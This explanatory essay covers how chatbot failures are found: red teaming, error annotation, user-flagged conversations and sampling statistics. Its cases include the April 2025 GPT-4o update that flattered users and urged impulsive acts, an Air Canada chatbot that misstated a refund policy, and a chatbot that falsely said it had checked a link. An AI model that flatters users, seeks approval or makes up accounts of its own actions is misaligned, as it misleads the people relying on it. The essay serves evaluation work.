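A 2023 US executive order, which Ahmad and colleagues quote, defined AI red teaming as organised testing that looks for weaknesses in an AI system. A developer could satisfy that definition, find serious flaws and release the system anyway. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and some way of holding developers accountable for the risks it uncovers.

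### An update that flattered its users

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a rare case in which a developer has publicly explained how it weighed testers' concerns against other evidence. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that, as well as flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The company finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

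Before the launch, the update did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's internal experts also spent time talking to the model, and some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no launch test for flattery, although its staff had been discussing that risk for some time. It launched the update on the basis of the good figures despite the testers' unease, and has since called this the wrong decision.

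The good figures were weaker evidence than they looked. The update added an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company's trials with users also included these ratings among their measures. The trials therefore partly tested whether the model had learned to get approval, much as Anthropic's scorer rated models that had been trained to get high scores from it. OpenAI's early assessment is that this reward probably contributed to the flattery, but the update also included several other changes.

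Error annotation could probably have caught the fault. Suppose raters had read the old and new versions' replies to the same 300 randomly chosen messages and marked each reply that agreed with or praised the user more than the facts justified. If they had marked 30 of the old replies and 60 of the new ones, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Raters would disagree about whether some replies were flattering, but this would matter less across so many replies.

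Red teaming could also have caught the model's excessive encouragement, with the right briefing. OpenAI's safety tests at the time dealt mostly with harm done by malicious users, and a tester posing as one has little reason to notice this fault. A tester posing as someone about to quit a job in a rage might have noticed it within a few messages.

OpenAI concluded that it should give such hands-on testing more weight and promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when it cannot measure them precisely. It also planned to add tests for flattery and, for some updates, early trials with volunteers.

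The case for trusting testers' hunches is weaker than this one episode suggests. OpenAI does not say how many testers had misgivings, or how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine. If testers find something slightly off in half of all updates, blocking every launch that makes them uneasy would stop many harmless ones. It would be more useful to ask the uneasy testers for the conversations that bothered them, work out what those conversations have in common, and have raters look for it in both the old and updated models.

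### A wrong answer about bereavement fares

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims ruling from British Columbia. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight. The site's chatbot said that the airline had reduced fares for bereaved passengers, and that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page that contradicted this advice, stating that the airline would not consider requests after the trip.

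Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights, applied for the reduction within a week and did not get it. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for its chatbot's answers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and rejected the idea that customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

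The ruling does not support using the case as an example of a language model's hallucination, as people often do. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT launched at the end of that month. The chatbot may have given an answer that an employee had written. If so, everyone who asked the question would have received the same wrong answer, and one careful check of the stored answers against the airline's policy would have found the mistake.

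If a language model did write the reply, a rater who could compare it with the linked page would easily have found the error, but one who saw only the conversation would probably have missed it.

A small random sample might also have missed the subject. If one conversation in 500 is about bereavement fares, a sample of 100 has about an 18% chance of including one. An airline can avoid this by going through its policies one at a time and checking a few conversations about each. If there are no conversations about a policy, someone who knows the rules can write questions about it. The airline could also have software compare every reply with the page it links to, since automated judges detect false statements almost as well as people do.

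Moffatt asked an ordinary question and believed the answer, so red teamers looking for tricks could easily have missed this fault, and satisfaction scores would not have revealed it.

The fault came to light through a complaint in February 2023, when Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot. Three days later, an employee admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. Complaints like this one make good test questions, which an airline could put to every new version of its assistant.

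The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It did not say how much testing would have been enough.

### What users complain about and what red teamers try

Moffatt wanted advice, which red teamers have rarely asked for. Weidinger and colleagues sorted red-teaming conversations from their own study (STAR), Anthropic and the DEF CON challenge into 20 themes. For comparison, they also sorted real conversations from 2023 that users had flagged because a chatbot behaved in a way they did not want. The table shows six of the themes as shares of each sample, calculated from the paper's counts.

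| Theme | Flagged by users | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Image analysis and software | 13.5% | below 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Refusals and AI training | 11.0% | 3.4% | 17.6% | 0.9% |
| Recommendations and fact-seeking | 3.4% | 0.3% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| Gender and race bias, mainly about women | 2.1% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% |
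| Requests for help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Advice was the most common theme among the flagged conversations, but it made up about 1% or less of each red-teaming set. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because a separate theme, "recommendations and fact-seeking", also includes requests for recommendations and was more common at DEF CON than among the flagged conversations. Together, the two themes make up 34% of the flagged conversations and 6% of the DEF CON set, which is still a large gap.

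Weidinger and colleagues advise caution about the whole comparison. Software grouped the conversations by text similarity, so the groups may reflect differences in style between users, red teamers and chatbots as well as differences in subject. The method also assumes that conversations are spread evenly over the range of possible ones, which is unlikely when red teamers keep returning to whatever works. Unlike some real users, their own red teamers could not upload documents, which may explain part of the gap for images and software. The researchers also compared existing collections instead of running an experiment in which only the method of red teaming varied. They conclude that red teaming needs to cover real-world failures better.

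The themes identify the topics of the flagged conversations but not the faults in them. A user who flags a conversation about which laptop to buy may be objecting to an invented price, a missing warning, a patronising tone or a refusal to name a brand. Someone would have to annotate the flagged conversations to find out which of these faults is common.

The paper has no matching breakdown of conversations that nobody flagged, so the 30% does not show that chatbots are especially bad at advice either. Conversations asking for advice would be flagged less often than average if they made up 40% of all conversations, and far more often if they made up only 10%. Users can also flag only what they notice, and Moffatt would have had no reason to flag anything at the time.

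Very few users ask a chatbot for help with an attack, but one useful answer could lead to deaths, so it makes sense for testers to spend more time on such requests than users do. Developers go wrong when they treat good results on malicious requests as evidence about the quality of the model's advice.

### Users who told the chatbot it was wrong

Flags show that a user was unhappy, but conversations can show how users deal with an error. For the master's thesis *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) looked for such exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Erdal removed conversations that were short, were not in English, contained computer code or had a lot of offensive content, which left 97,729.

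He searched these for user messages containing words like "wrong" or "incorrect", and for places where a chatbot apologised twice in a row. He read the matches and found 24 conversations in which a user treated something as an error and kept pursuing it. The thesis examines six of them closely.

Users handled errors in four ways. Some stated what they knew to be true. Some asked a question they already knew the answer to, in effect testing the chatbot. Others asked the chatbot to confirm their theory of what had happened, for example that it had hallucinated or deceived them, and some just complained. The thesis takes its title from a complaint by a user who had repeatedly asked for a link to laptop software and kept getting wrong ones.

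The chatbot's reply to that complaint contains a second hallucination. It apologised and suggested that the link might have changed since it last checked, but it had never checked any link. A rater who looks only for errors about laptops would pass this reply, and one who considers only tone might praise it. Erdal argues that chatbots' explanations of their own errors are generally misleading, because a language model has no memory of why it produced an earlier answer.

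A chatbot's apology doesn't show that it has recognised an error. Erdal recounts an experiment by Pütz and Esposito in which a chatbot wrongly said that 9,791 is not a prime number. When asked whether it was sure, it apologised and gave the right answer, but when asked again, it apologised and went back to the wrong one. A tester who stopped after the first question would have recorded a successful correction.

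The 24 conversations don't show how often these models made errors. The collection includes a conversation only if the user noticed the error, objected to it and kept objecting, in words the search covered. Most people who get a wrong answer probably either believe it or leave. Newer models may also respond differently, especially if they can look up a link before giving it.

The airline could still use a similar search to find conversations in which passengers write "that's wrong" and give them to its raters. This would find faults that no red teamer had thought of, but only those that passengers recognised during the conversation, so it would miss the one in Moffatt's.

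### How much a clean result can rule out

Suppose the airline's raters read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no false refund promise. The rate of such promises may still be well above zero. If a fault occurs in a share *r* of all conversations, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ

which is close to e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 conversations it gives 0.1%, or 1,000 false promises per million conversations. At 50,000 conversations a day, the airline's assistant could be making 50 of them daily.

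| Random conversations with no failure | Highest plausible rate per million | Failures a day at 50,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 30,000 | 1,500 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 30,000 | 100 | 5 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 | 0.05 |

These limits assume that raters notice every failure. If the airline planted 50 errors and raters caught 20, it would estimate that they catch 40% of failures. Reading 3,000 conversations would then provide no more evidence than reading 1,200 without missing a failure, and the limit would rise to 2,500 per million.

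For the largest chatbots, even the last row is not very reassuring. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each of them held one conversation a week, a fault in one conversation per million would affect 500 people a week. No team of raters can read three million conversations, so developers have to search deliberately for faults this rare.

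Attacks are harder to withstand than ordinary conversations, but 3,000 failed attacks are at least as reassuring as 3,000 clean conversations only if they cover the same situations as ordinary use. In the STAR sample, 1.3% of conversations fell under the main advice theme. At that share, 3,000 attacks would include about 39 on advice, and a model that failed in none of them could still have a failure rate of over 7% on advice. Even that figure assumes that the 39 resemble what ordinary users ask, but red teamers wrote them to make the model break a rule.

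A successful attack doesn't show how often a fault occurs in ordinary use either, but repeating the attack can provide one of the two numbers needed to estimate that rate. Microsoft's team repeats attacks automatically, partly to estimate how likely a particular failure is. The airline could do the same with its refund fault. Suppose the fault appears in 20% of repeated attempts to press for a refund on a Light fare. If the airline's records show that passengers do this in one conversation in 1,000, the fault should occur in about one conversation in 5,000 (0.02%). A random sample of 3,000 conversations would have a 55% chance of missing it.

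The main weakness of this estimate is that the red teamer's conversations may not resemble the passengers'. She may press harder than most passengers do, or her wording may happen to work unusually well. The airline can improve the estimate by replacing her opening messages with those from real conversations in which passengers asked for such refunds, and running them through the assistant many times.
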